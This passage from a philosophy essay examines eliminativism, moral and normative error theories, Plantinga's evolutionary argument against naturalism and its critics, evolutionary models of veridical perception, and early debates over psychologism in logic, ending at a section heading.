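In *Saving Belief* (1987), Lynne Rudder Baker accused eliminativists of "cognitive suicide". She worried that without beliefs, it is unclear how anybody could accept a thesis, have grounds for it or even assert it. This is broader than the quick version of the charge, that eliminativists believe there are no beliefs. The quick version is weak because an eliminativist can say that some better word will eventually describe the state he is in.

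1. The sentence "there are no beliefs" means something when an eliminativist says it.
2. What someone says means something only if it expresses a belief.
3. So there are beliefs.

If this argument works, it shows that nobody can truly say that there are no beliefs *now*, much as nobody can truly say aloud "I am not speaking". It does not show that eliminativism is contradictory, because the sentence "there are no beliefs" correctly describes the time before there were any animals.

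Churchland replied that premise 2 is a theory of meaning that assumes folk psychology, so an eliminativist can reject it too. He borrowed a parallel from Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, people thought that a vital spirit distinguished the living from the dead. A vitalist could have told someone who denied this that, if he was right, he had no vital spirit, so he must be dead and his words were meaningless noise. This argument is obviously bad because it assumes that only vital spirit could make someone alive, which is what the other person denies.

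The parallel defeats the argument as stated, but it has limits. Someone who denies vital spirit still agrees that people are alive and explains it some other way. Likewise, an eliminativist should agree that his sentences mean something, or do some similar job, and look for another explanation. Churchland can do this. He imagined that a spoken sentence might be a simplified projection of a much more complex brain state and carry information about that state. So he could give up beliefs without giving up every kind of representation. Rosenberg denies that anything is about anything, which is more like denying that anybody is alive.

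In "The Status of Content" (1990), Paul Boghossian made an objection that applies to Rosenberg. He said that for a state to have content just means that it is true under some conditions and not others. The arguments against content in brains apply equally to ink on paper. If they succeed, no sentence has conditions under which it is true, including the sentences in Rosenberg's books.

Rosenberg accepts this consequence. He suggests that eliminativists can adopt a view of truth like Quine's, on which calling a sentence true merely repeats it. Boghossian had argued that they can't, because anyone who says a sentence has no truth conditions needs a richer notion of truth. Rosenberg answers that nobody has a satisfactory richer notion, partly because of paradoxes such as "this sentence is false", so we shouldn't rely on one to refute him.

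He admits this leaves him with a problem. He wants to say that neuroscience is right about the brain and folk psychology is wrong, but he can't explain the difference by calling one true and the other false. So he supposes that successful theories share a real property that scientists and philosophers have yet to identify, and calls it "eurt" ("true" backwards). Unsuccessful theories are "eslaf". This may be consistent, but it is hard to see what being eurt could amount to unless it includes getting things right about brains, and a theory must be about brains to do that.

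### Mackie on the strangeness of values

Someone can accept that beliefs exist and still deny that there are facts about what people ought to do. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie denied that there are moral facts. Unlike expressivists, he thought people who make moral claims are trying to describe something. On his view, people who call cruelty wrong mean that it is to be avoided whatever anyone wants. In a passage quoted in LibreTexts' *Cognitivist and Anti Realist Theory One (Moral Error Theory)*, Mackie wrote that people who make moral judgments claim to point to something "objectively prescriptive" and that "these claims are all false".

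Mackie's best-known argument, the argument from queerness, is that objectively prescriptive facts would be unlike anything else we know of. The depth of a river gives people a reason to act only if they want something, such as to cross it. A moral fact would give everyone a reason to act whatever they wanted, and we would need some special faculty to detect it. Mackie also found it puzzling how moral facts could be connected with ordinary ones. We say that an act is wrong *because* it is a case of causing pain for fun, but it isn't clear what in the world this "because" refers to. He thought it simpler to suppose that people project their own attitudes onto the world.

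Physicists believe in some very strange things because they need them to explain what they observe, so strangeness alone isn't a decisive objection. But we can apparently explain why people condemn cruelty without assuming that cruelty really is wrong.

Rosenberg argues from evolution to a similar conclusion in *The Disenchanted Naturalist's Guide to Reality* (2009), an essay for the National Humanities Center. He claims that nearly everyone shares a core morality because natural selection favoured it. If that morality were also correct, we would need to explain how it came to be both selected and correct, and he rejects two explanations. Being selected can't make a norm correct, since selection can also favour racist norms. And our morality wasn't selected for being correct, since selection is not generally good at picking out true beliefs. He concludes that our core morality only feels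 right. He calls his view "nice nihilism" because selection mostly made us cooperative. But if selection is as bad at picking out true beliefs as he says, he also needs to explain why we should trust the science our evolved brains produced.

### From moral facts to facts about evidence

Mackie conceded that his opponents' best reply would be to find "companions in guilt", things just as strange that nobody is willing to give up. In *The Normative Web* (2007), Terence Cuneo proposed epistemic facts, which are facts about what we have reason to believe, as such companions.

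1. If there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts.
2. There are epistemic facts.
3. So there are moral facts.

Cuneo defends premise 1 by arguing that the features that make moral facts look strange belong to epistemic facts too. If cruelty is wrong, it is wrong even for people who enjoy it. Likewise, the man who hears how the film ends has a reason to believe it even though he would rather not know. For premise 2, Cuneo argues that the error theorist faces a dilemma. If she says there are reasons to believe her theory, she contradicts it, because on that theory there are no such reasons. If she says there are none, she can't accuse anyone who rejects her theory of a rational mistake.

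The second option is less bad than it sounds. Jonas Olson, who defends the moral error theory, points out that an argument can show that something is true without showing that anyone ought to believe it. Premises imply their conclusion whether or not there are any reasons to believe anything. The error theorist can therefore argue for her view without contradicting herself. She can say that her opponents' beliefs are false, but not that they ought to change them.

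Christopher Cowie rejects premise 1 in *Morality and Epistemic Judgement* (2019). He thinks claims about evidence can be true without any of the facts Mackie objected to. On this approach, to call the wet street good evidence of rain is to say how strongly it supports that conclusion, for instance how likely it makes rain. This can be true whatever the woman wants, and it involves no demand. Moral claims do purport to make demands, so one can give them up and keep claims about evidence.

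Treating epistemic claims as ordinary claims about likelihood is plausible for "the evidence supports it", but less so for "she ought to believe it", which seems to mean something more. Cowie could deny that it means more. But if an "ought" that seemed to bind everyone is really an ordinary claim about likelihood, then perhaps "cruelty is wrong" is an ordinary claim about suffering, and Mackie's argument is much weaker. So Cowie has to show that moral claims involve a special authority that epistemic claims lack.

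### An error theory about everything normative

Bart Streumer accepts Cuneo's first premise and rejects his second. In *Unbelievable Errors*, Streumer (2017) defends an error theory about all normative judgements, including judgements about reasons for belief. In a blog post for Oxford University Press, *Are there true philosophical theories that we cannot believe?*, he explains that on this view lying is not wrong, but it is not permissible either, because the property of being permissible does not exist.

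He argues by elimination. He rejects expressivism and attempts to identify normative properties with natural ones, which leaves irreducible normative properties. In a review of the book, Koons (2018) sets out the main argument against them, roughly as follows.

1. If there are normative properties, they supervene on non-normative ones.
2. So for every normative property there is a non-normative one, perhaps an endless list of alternatives, that exactly the same things have in every possible case.
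3. Properties that the same things have in every possible case are the same property.
4. So no normative property is irreducible.

Koons rejects premise 3. All triangles, and no other closed figures, have angles that add up to 180 degrees. But being a triangle explains having angles with that sum, so these seem to be two properties. Streumer can insist that they are one property under two descriptions, but anyone would have to be very sure of this to conclude that nobody has any reason to believe anything.

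Streumer says that he can't believe his own conclusion. Anyone who understands the theory knows it implies that there is no reason to believe it, and he thinks nobody can be fully confident of something while thinking there is no reason for it. It would be hard, for example, to believe that Socrates was a philosopher while thinking there is no reason at all to believe this. Streumer is surely right to add that a theory can be true even if nobody can believe it.

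Hyun and Sampson (2014), in *On Believing the Error Theory*, doubt that the error theory is unbelievable. They imagine a world where children learn the theory at school, sing hymns about Mackie on Sundays and never hear of any alternative. It would be surprising if none of them believed it. They also note that someone convinced by sceptical arguments may think there is no reason to trust her senses but still trust them. Streumer's principle seems to fail for beliefs that people can't help having. It is more plausible for beliefs that people reach by argument, so he may be right about most philosophers but wrong about the children.

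Streumer thinks unbelievability protects his theory from the most common objection, that we are far surer that torturing children for fun is wrong than we are of any error theory. He argues that we are surer only because we can't believe the theory. Hyun and Sampson answer that a claim can seem true to someone who doesn't believe it, so our inability to believe the theory doesn't explain why it seems so implausible. Koons adds that Streumer needs evidence that his explanation is correct, not just possible.

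Streumer also says that the theory can't undermine anyone's moral convictions, because nobody can believe it. But in reply to Cuneo, he says that we have reason to come close to believing it, for instance by believing different parts of it at different times. Hyun and Sampson point out that one of those parts is the moral error theory. If we have reason to believe that part, the theory does threaten our moral convictions. If we don't, we make no rational mistake by ignoring the theory. And according to the theory, we have no reason to come close to believing it, because there are no reasons.

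## Whether minds shaped by natural selection can be trusted

Rosenberg thinks that evolution gives us no reason to trust our moral beliefs, but he trusts the science that evolved brains have produced. The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga thinks a naturalist isn't entitled to trust either. C. S. Lewis had asked how evidence could lead anyone to a belief if nerve firings are enough to cause it. Plantinga instead asks how likely it is that unguided evolution would produce creatures whose beliefs are mostly true.

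Plantinga uses "naturalism" to mean the belief that there is no such person as God or anything like God. He also assumes that naturalists are materialists, who take beliefs to be structures in the brain. He objects to the combination of evolution with naturalism, as he explains in *Evolution versus Naturalism*, but not to evolution itself, which he thinks God could have guided.

1. If naturalism and evolution are both true, the probability that our cognitive faculties are reliable is low, or we can't tell what it is.
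2. Anyone who accepts naturalism and evolution, and sees this, has a defeater for the belief that her faculties are reliable.
3. Anyone with a defeater for that belief has a defeater for all her beliefs, because her faculties produced them.
4. So she has a defeater for naturalism and evolution, and can't rationally accept them together.

A defeater is a belief that removes one's justification for another belief. Our cognitive faculties include perception, memory and reason, and they are reliable if the great majority of the beliefs they produce are true.

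Plantinga calls the first premise "Darwin's Doubt". In an 1881 letter, Darwin wondered whether we could trust the convictions of a mind that had developed from those of lower animals. He may have meant religious and philosophical convictions, not everyday beliefs. Patricia Churchland, herself a naturalist, wrote in 1987 that the main job of a nervous system is to get the body's parts where they should be for survival, and that truth "definitely takes the hindmost".

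### How beliefs might be related to behaviour

Plantinga asks us to imagine creatures much like us who evolved without guidance on another planet, so that we are not prejudiced in our own favour. Selection acts on their behaviour. Whether it also tends to give them true beliefs depends on how their beliefs relate to that behaviour, and he lists four possibilities.

- Their beliefs don't cause their behaviour at all.
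- Their beliefs cause their behaviour, but not because of their content. This is semantic epiphenomenalism. What a belief is about matters no more to what they do than the words of Dretske's soprano matter to the glass she shatters.
- The content of their beliefs causes their behaviour, but the creatures would be better off without it.
- The content of their beliefs causes their behaviour and helps them survive.

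Plantinga argues that in the first two cases, natural selection cannot favor beliefs for being true, so it would be surprising if most of the creatures' beliefs were true. He considers the third case too unlikely to matter.

The fourth case is the common-sense view, and Plantinga sees room for doubt even here, because what people do depends on their desires as well as their beliefs. Suppose a prehistoric man called Paul runs away from a tiger. He may believe that it is dangerous and want to live. Or he may think the tiger is a friendly cat, want to pet it, and believe that running away is the best way to do so. He survives either way. His false beliefs don't have to be so eccentric. If Paul thinks that every plant and animal is a witch, then all his beliefs of the form "that witch is good to eat" are false, but he will still eat the right things. Plantinga adds that naturalists themselves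 think religious belief is nearly universal, useful and false.

### The first sum

Plantinga puts rough numbers on this, though he calls the idea of a real calculation "laughable". He combines the two cases in which content does nothing and gives them a probability of 0.7, supposing naturalism and evolution to be true. That leaves 0.3 for content that causes behaviour. If content does cause behaviour, he allows a 0.9 chance that the creatures' faculties are reliable. If it doesn't, he puts the chance at 0.2. The overall probability is the average of these two chances, weighted by how likely each case is:

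0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41

Plantinga says one can change the figures a good deal without much affecting the result. Raising 0.9 to 1 gives only 0.44. But if content is as likely to cause behaviour as not, the probability that our faculties are reliable is 0.55, which makes them more likely reliable than not.

The result depends heavily on the 0.7. Plantinga chooses this figure because a brain structure would apparently move the muscles in the same way if it had a different content. This is a version of the exclusion problem, and anyone who accepts one of the replies to that problem will choose a much lower figure. Neels (2021), in *Interpreting the Probabilities in Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, points out that most people find it obvious that their beliefs affect what they do. If someone gives this view a probability of 0.95 and keeps Plantinga's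 other figures, the probability that our faculties are reliable is 0.865, which is too high to give us reason to distrust them. Neels also doubts that naturalism makes the common-sense view less likely, since physicalists often reject dualism because it seems to leave beliefs with no effects.

The kind of probability involved is also unclear. Plantinga prefers to treat it as objective, meaning independent of what anyone believes. But a probability *given* naturalism is normally defined only if naturalism has some chance of being true. Traditional theists think God exists necessarily, so for them the objective chance of naturalism is zero. Neels concludes that a theist has to treat the figures as reasonable degrees of belief. Plantinga then needs to explain why it would be unreasonable to start out confident that beliefs guide action. This is awkward for him, because he has long held that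 people can reasonably believe in God without any argument, and a naturalist might claim the same right for a much more ordinary belief.

### A thousand coin tosses

A reductive materialist will object that a brain structure couldn't have the same physical properties and a different content, because having that content just is having those properties. Plantinga grants that content would then cause behaviour, but answers that the physical properties would cause the same helpful behaviour whether the content was true or false. He concludes that we should give each belief an even chance of being true. If a creature has 1,000 independent beliefs, and at least three quarters of them must be true for it to count as reliable, the probability that it is reliable is below 10⁻⁵⁸. He thinks the same reasoning applies if content merely supervenes on physical properties.

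The calculation correctly gives the chance of getting at least 750 heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, but beliefs differ from coin tosses in two ways that matter here.

Beliefs, unlike coin tosses, tend to be true or false together. Suppose the 1,000 beliefs come in ten groups of 100, and each group depends on a single assumption, so its beliefs are either all true or all false. Each belief still has an even chance of being true. At least eight of the ten groups now have to be true, which has a probability of 56/1,024, or about 5%. That is low, but more than 10⁵⁶ times as high as before. If all 1,000 beliefs depend on a single assumption, the probability is 50%. Plantinga's own example is of this kind, since a single mistake about witches makes nearly all of Paul's beliefs false.

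A belief is also usually a response to something. Marques Segundo (2023), in *Darwin's doubt or Plantinga's conviction*, argues that giving a belief an even chance of being true assumes what Plantinga set out to prove. Suppose there is a predator nearby half of the time, and an animal believes there is one on 95% of the occasions when there is and on 5% of the occasions when there isn't. When the animal has the belief, it is true 95% of the time. The figure falls to 50% only if the animal is just as likely to form the belief when there is no predator as when there is one, which is what it means for the animal to be unreliable.

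The assumption that each belief has an even chance of being true matters even more than the assumption of independence. If each of 1,000 independent beliefs had an 80% chance of being true, the probability that at least 750 were true would be above 99.9%. The tiny figure therefore adds almost nothing to the assumption of an even chance.

Plantinga can reply that this confuses detecting a predator with having a true belief about it. He can grant that a certain brain state occurs almost only when a tiger is near, and still ask why that state should be the belief that a tiger is near rather than the belief that a friendly cat is near. If the state could have any content at all, an animal might detect tigers very well and still have many false beliefs.

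### Whether any content could go with any behaviour

The British philosopher Stephen Law denies that a brain state that causes a given behaviour could have just any belief content. In a paper reproduced in Secular Frontier's *Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism refuted*, he imagines a thirsty man who will die unless he walks five miles south to the only water. Some structure in the man's brain, together with a strong desire for water, makes him walk south. Law thinks we can tell just by reflecting on what beliefs are that this structure is much more likely to be the belief that there is water to the south than the belief that there is water to the north, or that Paris is the capital of Bolivia. If so, a man whose brain state sends him north probably believes, falsely, that there is water to the north, and he will die, so the men who survive will mostly be those with true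 beliefs.

This would hold even if semantic epiphenomenalism were true. A state that sends thirsty people south counts for that reason, other things being equal, as a belief about water in the south, even if the content of the belief doesn't cause the man to go there. Law claims only that content is connected to tendencies to behave, not that it consists of nothing else, and he thinks the connection would hold even if beliefs were states of an immaterial soul.

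The weak point in Law's argument is its assumption that the man wants water. A man who wanted to avoid water and believed that it lay to the north would also walk south. So a defender of Law has to consider everything the man does, rather than connect beliefs with behaviour one at a time. When he arrives he drinks, and to explain that we would have to give him another peculiar desire or another false belief. Christopher Stephens, whose work Neels discusses, concedes that false beliefs and bad desires can cancel out in a particular case. But he identifies a range of conditions in which selection on general rules for forming beliefs and desires favours accurate ones.

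Plantinga has answered a related argument by Donald Davidson, who held that nobody could be mostly wrong about the world, because to interpret people at all we have to take most of their beliefs to be true. Plantinga replied that this shows at most that we couldn't understand a creature with mostly false beliefs, not that no such creature could exist. That is a reasonable reply to Davidson, but it doesn't answer Law's claim, which is about what the creature's states mean, whether or not anyone interprets them. Law admits that he is only suggesting that such connections exist, and that Plantinga might be able to show that they are unlikely if naturalism is true. But until somebody shows this, the assumption that each belief has an even chance of being true has little support.

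### What selection had to work with

Law's reply doesn't rule out false beliefs about witches. Someone who thinks "that witch-tree has ripe fruit" behaves just like someone who thinks "that tree has ripe fruit", so nothing in their behaviour favours the true belief.

Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, answer that selection acts only on traits that some organisms actually have. Machine guns would help zebras, but no ancestral zebra had one. Likewise, a system of false but useful beliefs could have spread only if some of our ancestors had it, and Plantinga gives no evidence that they did. Nobody has shown that reliable minds were available either. But Plantinga's argument requires a low probability that evolved minds are reliable, and he can't establish that by imagining alternatives.

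Fitelson and Sober also find a mistake in the inference Plantinga draws from Churchland's remark. Suppose that once we know how useful a set of beliefs is, learning that it is true doesn't help us predict whether it will spread. True beliefs could still be more likely to spread than false ones. Similarly, a barometer reading doesn't help us predict rain once we know a storm is coming, but if we don't know about the storm, a low reading is a good sign of rain. In the same way, truth could be a good sign that beliefs are useful, and therefore that they will spread.

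Even if witch-beliefs did spread, calling them simply false understates what the people who hold them know. Paul is wrong about witches but right about where the fruit is, whether it is ripe and how far he has to climb. His mistake is a reason to distrust him about witches, but hardly about everything.

### Whether the doubt defeats itself

Plantinga argues by analogy that a low probability, or one that nobody can determine, is enough for a defeater. If you buy a thermometer and then learn that the factory's owner hates technology and makes at least some of his instruments unreliable, you shouldn't trust its reading, even if you have no idea how many are faulty. If you land on a distant planet and find a device that produces English sentences about whether Caesar had eggs for breakfast, you shouldn't believe them, since you don't know who made the device or what for.

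Plantinga also says that the naturalist cannot remove her doubt by investigating. If she had her faculties tested at a laboratory, she would be relying on those faculties to believe that the laboratory existed and had passed her. Her faculties would also have produced the premises of any argument she gave. He quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who said it would be ridiculous to settle whether a man is honest by asking him.

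If the naturalist really had a defeater for everything she believes, Plantinga would be right that no argument could remove it. So the important question is whether she has one. Fitelson and Sober point out that the chance of drawing the seven of diamonds from a shuffled pack is only 1 in 52, but if you draw it, you shouldn't doubt that you did or that the pack was normal. We use all our evidence to judge whether something improbable has happened. A naturalist may likewise have grounds for trusting her faculties that don't come from evolutionary theory.

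They also note that a defeater for the claim that the *great bulk* of our beliefs are true would leave more modest claims untouched. Someone might have to give up the belief that at least 90% of her beliefs are true and still be entitled to think that at least half are. Plantinga needs a defeater for much more modest claims as well.

In *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), Plantinga also made a companion argument that naturalism with evolution is probably false, given that our faculties are reliable. He assumed that their reliability is almost certain, that it is unlikely on naturalism and likely on theism, and that these two views are about equally probable and have no serious rival. These assumptions are inconsistent. If the probability that our faculties are reliable is 0.41 on naturalism and 1 on theism, the overall probability is 0.5 × 0.41 + 0.5 × 1, or about 0.7, which isn't almost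 certain. Plantinga has since acknowledged that he confused the probability of reliability considered by itself with its probability given everything else we know. He has offered a repair, and he correctly says that his main argument doesn't depend on this one.

Merricks (2002) gives the most thorough criticism of the second premise in *Conditional Probability and Defeat*. He examines the cases Plantinga uses to support it and finds that each differs from the naturalist's situation. In one case, we have no reason to trust the faculties of creatures on another planet until we get evidence about them. But the naturalist was justified in trusting her own faculties before she thought about evolution, and Plantinga agrees that this trust needs no argument. In another, a person believes that a demon created her and gave her mostly false beliefs. She certainly has a defeater, but she thinks her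 faculties *are* unreliable, whereas the naturalist has learned only that hers were unlikely to turn out reliable.

Merricks offers a closer comparison. He has used the same telephone for years without trouble, and then learns that nearly all of its manufacturer's phones are unreliable. The sensible conclusion is that he was lucky to get a reliable one.

This comparison isn't perfect either, because he could check the phone with his own ears, but nobody can check all her faculties at once without using them. Plantinga has a better case in *Where the Conflict Really Lies* (2011). He imagines learning that he has taken a drug that makes 95% of users cognitively unreliable. He was justified in trusting his faculties before he learned this, but it seems he should now doubt them.

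But the drug is worrying because there is good evidence about what it does to people, and nobody has comparable evidence about what unguided evolution does to minds. The figure of 0.41 comes mostly from a guess about how content is related to the brain, and it would be odd to give up all one's beliefs because of such a guess. Plantinga says that not knowing the probability is reason enough for doubt. But Fitelson and Sober point out that most people have no idea how probable special relativity is given that birds fly, and this is no reason to doubt special relativity. Plantinga can answer that the origin of our faculties is relevant to their reliability in a way that the flight of birds is not relevant to relativity. Merricks thinks a principle about origins is the most promising way to repair the argument, but he couldn't find a plausible one.

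Theists are not obviously better off against a thoroughgoing sceptic. Someone who trusts her reasoning because God designed it has used her reasoning to reach that view.

### Useful perception against true perception

Philosophers have conducted this dispute mainly through thought experiments about tigers. Marques Segundo objects that Plantinga offers no model in which creatures with more reliable minds compete against creatures with less reliable ones, which a biologist would use to try to find out which would win. Cognitive scientists have built such models for perception, and some of the results seem at first to support Plantinga.

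In *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) set up what they call interface games, in which pairs of players from an infinite population choose among three territories, each with an amount of food between 1 and 100. A "truth" player sees the exact amounts. A "simple" player sees only green if the amount is above some threshold and red if it is below. Seeing more takes time and energy, so the simple player chooses first and the truth player spends more energy on its information. Strategies that do better become more common in the next generation. For most thresholds, the simple strategy drove the truth strategy to extinction.

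Simple players still see something true, since green territories do have more food than red ones. So the researchers tried a harder case, in which a middling amount is best and too little or too much is bad. They compared the truth strategy with two strategies that see three colours. One gives each colour to a single unbroken range of amounts. The other, the "interface" strategy, groups amounts by how good they are, so very small and very large amounts look the same. The interface strategy eliminated both rivals once seeing the truth reduced the truth player's expected payoff by more than roughly 4.3%. With thirty resources in each territory, a reduction of more than 0.5% was enough.

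When information was free, a truth player in a population of truth players scored 63.4 on average, compared with 60.8 for an interface player. With an information cost of 10%, the scores were 57.0 and 60.4. Accuracy still helped players in this game, but its cost exceeded its benefit. The interface strategy's victory over the other three-colour strategy is more telling because both had the same information cost. A creature that can see only three colours does better to use them to mark what is good for it. Mark and colleagues say only that selection *can* drive true perception to extinction, not that it always does.

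*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021) later presented a more general theorem. According to the theorem, a creature that maximises its expected payoff does consistently better than one that estimates the true state of the world and acts on the estimate. The advantage grows with the number of things the creature can perceive. Donald Hoffman, who worked on both projects, concludes that what we see resembles the icons on a computer screen, which are useful because they hide the computer's inner workings. He thinks even space and time may be features of our perception rather than of the world itself.

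The theorem is less surprising than this conclusion. Suppose a mushroom's appearance leaves a 60% chance that it is safe and a 40% chance that it is deadly. A creature that acts only on the most likely state of the world will eat it. A creature that weighs the payoffs will leave it alone. But the second creature is responding to an accurate estimate of the risk. It does better because it takes into account the 40% chance of death that the first ignores, so its success doesn't show that it is out of touch with the world.

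### Many goals and one pair of eyes

The 2010 games also gave each creature only one task. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, consider a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. If the frog only had to choose where to lay its eggs, it could safely see very fresh and very salty pools as the same. But suppose it also eats larvae that live in fresh water. Then it needs to tell those pools apart, using the same eyes it uses to choose where to lay its eggs.

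They tested this by simulating 1,000 agents, each of which saw eleven amounts of a resource as either red or green. The first generation's ways of seeing were random. In each generation the agents made 100 choices, and those that chose well had more offspring, which inherited their way of seeing with occasional mutations. The researchers counted a way of seeing as veridical, or true to the world, if every amount that looked red was smaller than every amount that looked green, or the other way round. Only about 1% of the possible ways of seeing met this standard.

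They ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations each for every number of tasks. With one task, a veridical way of seeing became the most common in only 8% of the simulations. This rose to 12% with five tasks, to more than half with 200 and to 97% with 2,000. Two tasks could be enough if they were different enough. A veridical way of seeing then became the most common in every simulation when the two tasks had very little in common, and in 91% when their payoffs overlapped by about half.

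The result depends on the assumption that goals can't change how things look, which some psychologists dispute. It also depends on nearby amounts having similar payoffs, though otherwise there would be little point in perceiving amounts at all. "Veridical" is also a modest standard here, since the winners could distinguish large amounts from small ones, much like the simple players of 2010, but were far from knowing exact amounts. The two sets of results don't conflict, because selection can eliminate perception that is more detailed than a creature can use and still preserve perception that gets the order of things right.

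Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, a recent preprint, gives a mathematical account that covers both. Suppose a creature has one fixed way of perceiving and faces a range of tasks. If it sees two states of the world as the same, it will sometimes treat them alike when it shouldn't. The cost depends on how common the states are and on the average, over all its tasks, of the squared difference between their payoffs:

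σ²(w₁, w₂) = average of (f(w₁) − f(w₂))²

Here w₁ and w₂ are the two states, and f gives the payoff of a state for a particular task. Suppose a very fresh pool and a very salty one are equally bad for the frog's eggs, but are worth 10 and 1 for finding food. The squared difference is then 0 for eggs and 81 for food. If half the frog's tasks concern eggs and half food, the average is 40.5, and a frog that sees the pools as the same will do worse than one that can tell them apart. If all its tasks concerned eggs, the average would be 0 and confusing the pools would do it no harm.

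Dalla Riva proves that, within the limits of what a creature can perceive, selection favours keeping exactly the distinctions that its tasks require. With a single task, the result is Hoffman's interface. As tasks become more varied, the number of distinctions worth keeping stays the same or grows. This seems the best available answer to the question Hoffman raised, and it partly supports both sides. Humans do so many different things that their perception should track a great deal of the world, but selection does not favour tracking differences that have never mattered to anything they do.

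### From perception to reasoning

These models bear on only part of Plantinga's argument. They support a fairly high chance of reliability if what creatures perceive guides what they do. They don't help decide whether content guides behaviour, because the red and green states in them have no content beyond what the modellers assign. They also don't rule out the case of the witches, because a creature could keep every distinction it needs and still have a false theory about what it was distinguishing.

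These models are even weaker evidence about abstract reasoning, because none of the reasoning in them evolves. In Berke's simulations, every agent knows the payoffs for its current task and correctly works out which colour is the better choice. A creature that maximises its expected payoff also has to combine probabilities and payoffs correctly, or at least behave as if it did. So it would be a mistake to cite the "fitness beats truth" theorem as evidence that evolution makes us bad at reasoning, because the theorem compares creatures that already calculate well.

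One can still extend the idea behind the newer models to rules of inference. Such a rule is a bit like the frog's eyes, since people have to use the same rule to reason about tigers, berries and neighbours. A rule that led from truths to falsehoods might be harmless in one of these areas but would probably cause trouble in another. Fitelson and Sober similarly suggest that modus ponens may be useful both for avoiding tigers and for doing quantum physics. This is a reason to expect some general competence in reasoning, but not proof of it, and psychologists have found many systematic errors in how people judge probabilities. The argument might explain why people tend to reason well, but it doesn't explain what makes a rule of logic correct.

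The argument has less force for subjects that never affected anyone's survival. Stephens speaks of beliefs that selection "sandwiches". People who are too ready to think mushrooms safe get poisoned, and people who are too reluctant go hungry, so selection pushes beliefs toward the truth from both sides. Metaphysical beliefs face no similar pressure. Philosophers disagree about whether a tiger is wholly present at each moment or only a slice of it is, but people who hold either view need to run from it to survive.

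Plantinga has suggested a narrower argument along these lines, aimed only at our capacity for metaphysics, and Neels thinks it is promising. Naturalism is a metaphysical view, so a naturalist might still have a defeater for it. This version is more plausible than the original, but it leaves perception, memory and simple inference unchallenged. If these are reliable, people can use them to build instruments, keep records and check one another's work, and so learn about things that never mattered to their ancestors. They can then defend evolution on ordinary scientific evidence. Whether they can also defend naturalism depends on how far it goes beyond that evidence, and the same question applies to theism, which is also a metaphysical view.

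## Whether facts about nature can explain the authority of logic

Natural selection may have made people fairly good at reasoning, but something still has to make one rule of inference correct and another incorrect. Many nineteenth-century philosophers looked for it in psychology. Logic is about judgements and inferences, they argued, and these happen in people's minds, so logic belongs to the science of the mind. Psychologism, as critics came to call this, is the view that the laws of logic are laws about how people think. John Stuart Mill, for example, traced the law that a statement and its denial can't both be true to the fact that belief and disbelief are mental states that exclude each other. (He also wrote that logic is about things and not about our ideas of them, and scholars still disagree about which view was really his.)

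### Laws of thought and laws of truth

Frege thought psychologism depended on an ambiguity in the phrase "law of thought". *Psychologism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) explains that he distinguished laws that describe what happens from laws that prescribe what ought to happen. Psychologists can describe the conditions under which people *take* something to be true, but that doesn't settle whether it is true. Frege compared the laws of truth to "boundary stones set in an eternal foundation", which our thinking can overrun but not move. If everyone began to infer that the truck had come whenever the street was wet, the inference would still lead from truths to falsehoods. And if we based norms of thought on psychological laws, they would only require people to go on thinking as they already do, so nobody could use them to criticise a habit of thought.

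Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, added several arguments in 1900 that the laws of logic are not psychological laws. Psychological laws are vague. People who believe P, and believe that if P then Q, will usually believe Q if they are paying attention, whereas modus ponens, the rule that Q follows from P and "if P then Q", has no exceptions. Psychologists also have to establish their laws by observation, which makes the laws very probable at best, and we can always imagine that people had thought differently. We don't learn from observation that modus ponens is valid, and Husserl held that it could not have been otherwise. Modus ponens also doesn't mention minds. Finally, if the laws of logic described how people think, nobody could commit a fallacy, any more than a planet can disobey the law of gravity. But people do commit fallacies, and the laws still apply to them.

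### How the defenders of psychologism replied

Moritz Schlick, who later led the Vienna Circle of philosophers, answered the argument from vagueness in 1910. He said that if the laws of logic are psychological laws, then some psychological laws are exact, and that Husserl had assumed none are. This is a fair reply. The Dutch psychologist Gerardus Heymans accepted that logic rests on observation. He thought that all we know about the law of non-contradiction is that probably all human beings reject contradictions, and that we are surer of this than of other psychological laws only because we repeat the experiment all day.

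Heymans also denied that fallacies break the laws of thought. In his view, someone who draws a bad conclusion has misunderstood the premises and then reasoned correctly from what he took them to mean. This must sometimes happen, as when a man hears "if the truck came, the street is wet" as "*only* if the truck came" and concludes from a wet street that the truck came. But Heymans needs this to be true of every fallacy, and if we may always invent a misunderstanding that makes the reasoning correct, no observation could count against his view.

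Benno Erdmann, Frege's and Husserl's main target, said that logic is necessary only for creatures with minds like ours, and that it might change if our minds did. Husserl called this absurd, arguing that the same judgement can't be true for one species and false for another. Most recent critics think Husserl assumed what he had to prove. One of them, Jack Meiland, also defended Erdmann against the complaint that the laws of logic don't refer to minds, by pointing out that the laws of planetary motion hold because of gravity but don't refer to it.

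Meiland also found it unclear how Erdmann could think that another logic was possible, since Erdmann thought that our logic sets the limits of what we can think. Remmel Nunn suggested an answer in 1978. A computer might be built to make a certain logical mistake systematically, and it could never detect the mistake because it would check its work with the same faulty rule. Likewise, the miswired card machine prints "the truck came" when it shouldn't, and it would find nothing wrong if it checked the result with the same wiring. For all we can prove, we might be in the same position.

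The miswired machine makes Erdmann's possibility intelligible, but it supports Frege's view more. The machine produces false cards from true ones whether or not it can detect the error, so there is a fact about which rules preserve truth that doesn't depend on how the machine works.

Frege's alternative also leaves something unexplained. He thought the laws of logic are basically descriptive, and that any descriptive law, including a law of physics, can be read as a requirement to think in accordance with it. The authority of logic is then just the authority of truth. Richard Kroner objected in 1909 that facts support only a conditional kind of "ought". For example, if you want to ride well, you ought to sit tight, because people who don't sit tight ride badly. But "every reasoner ought to think what is true" doesn't seem to depend on what the reasoner wants, and Kroner thought it was not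 based on any further fact. If he was right, it is no easier to get an "ought" from an eternal truth than from a fact about the brain.

### Achilles and the Tortoise

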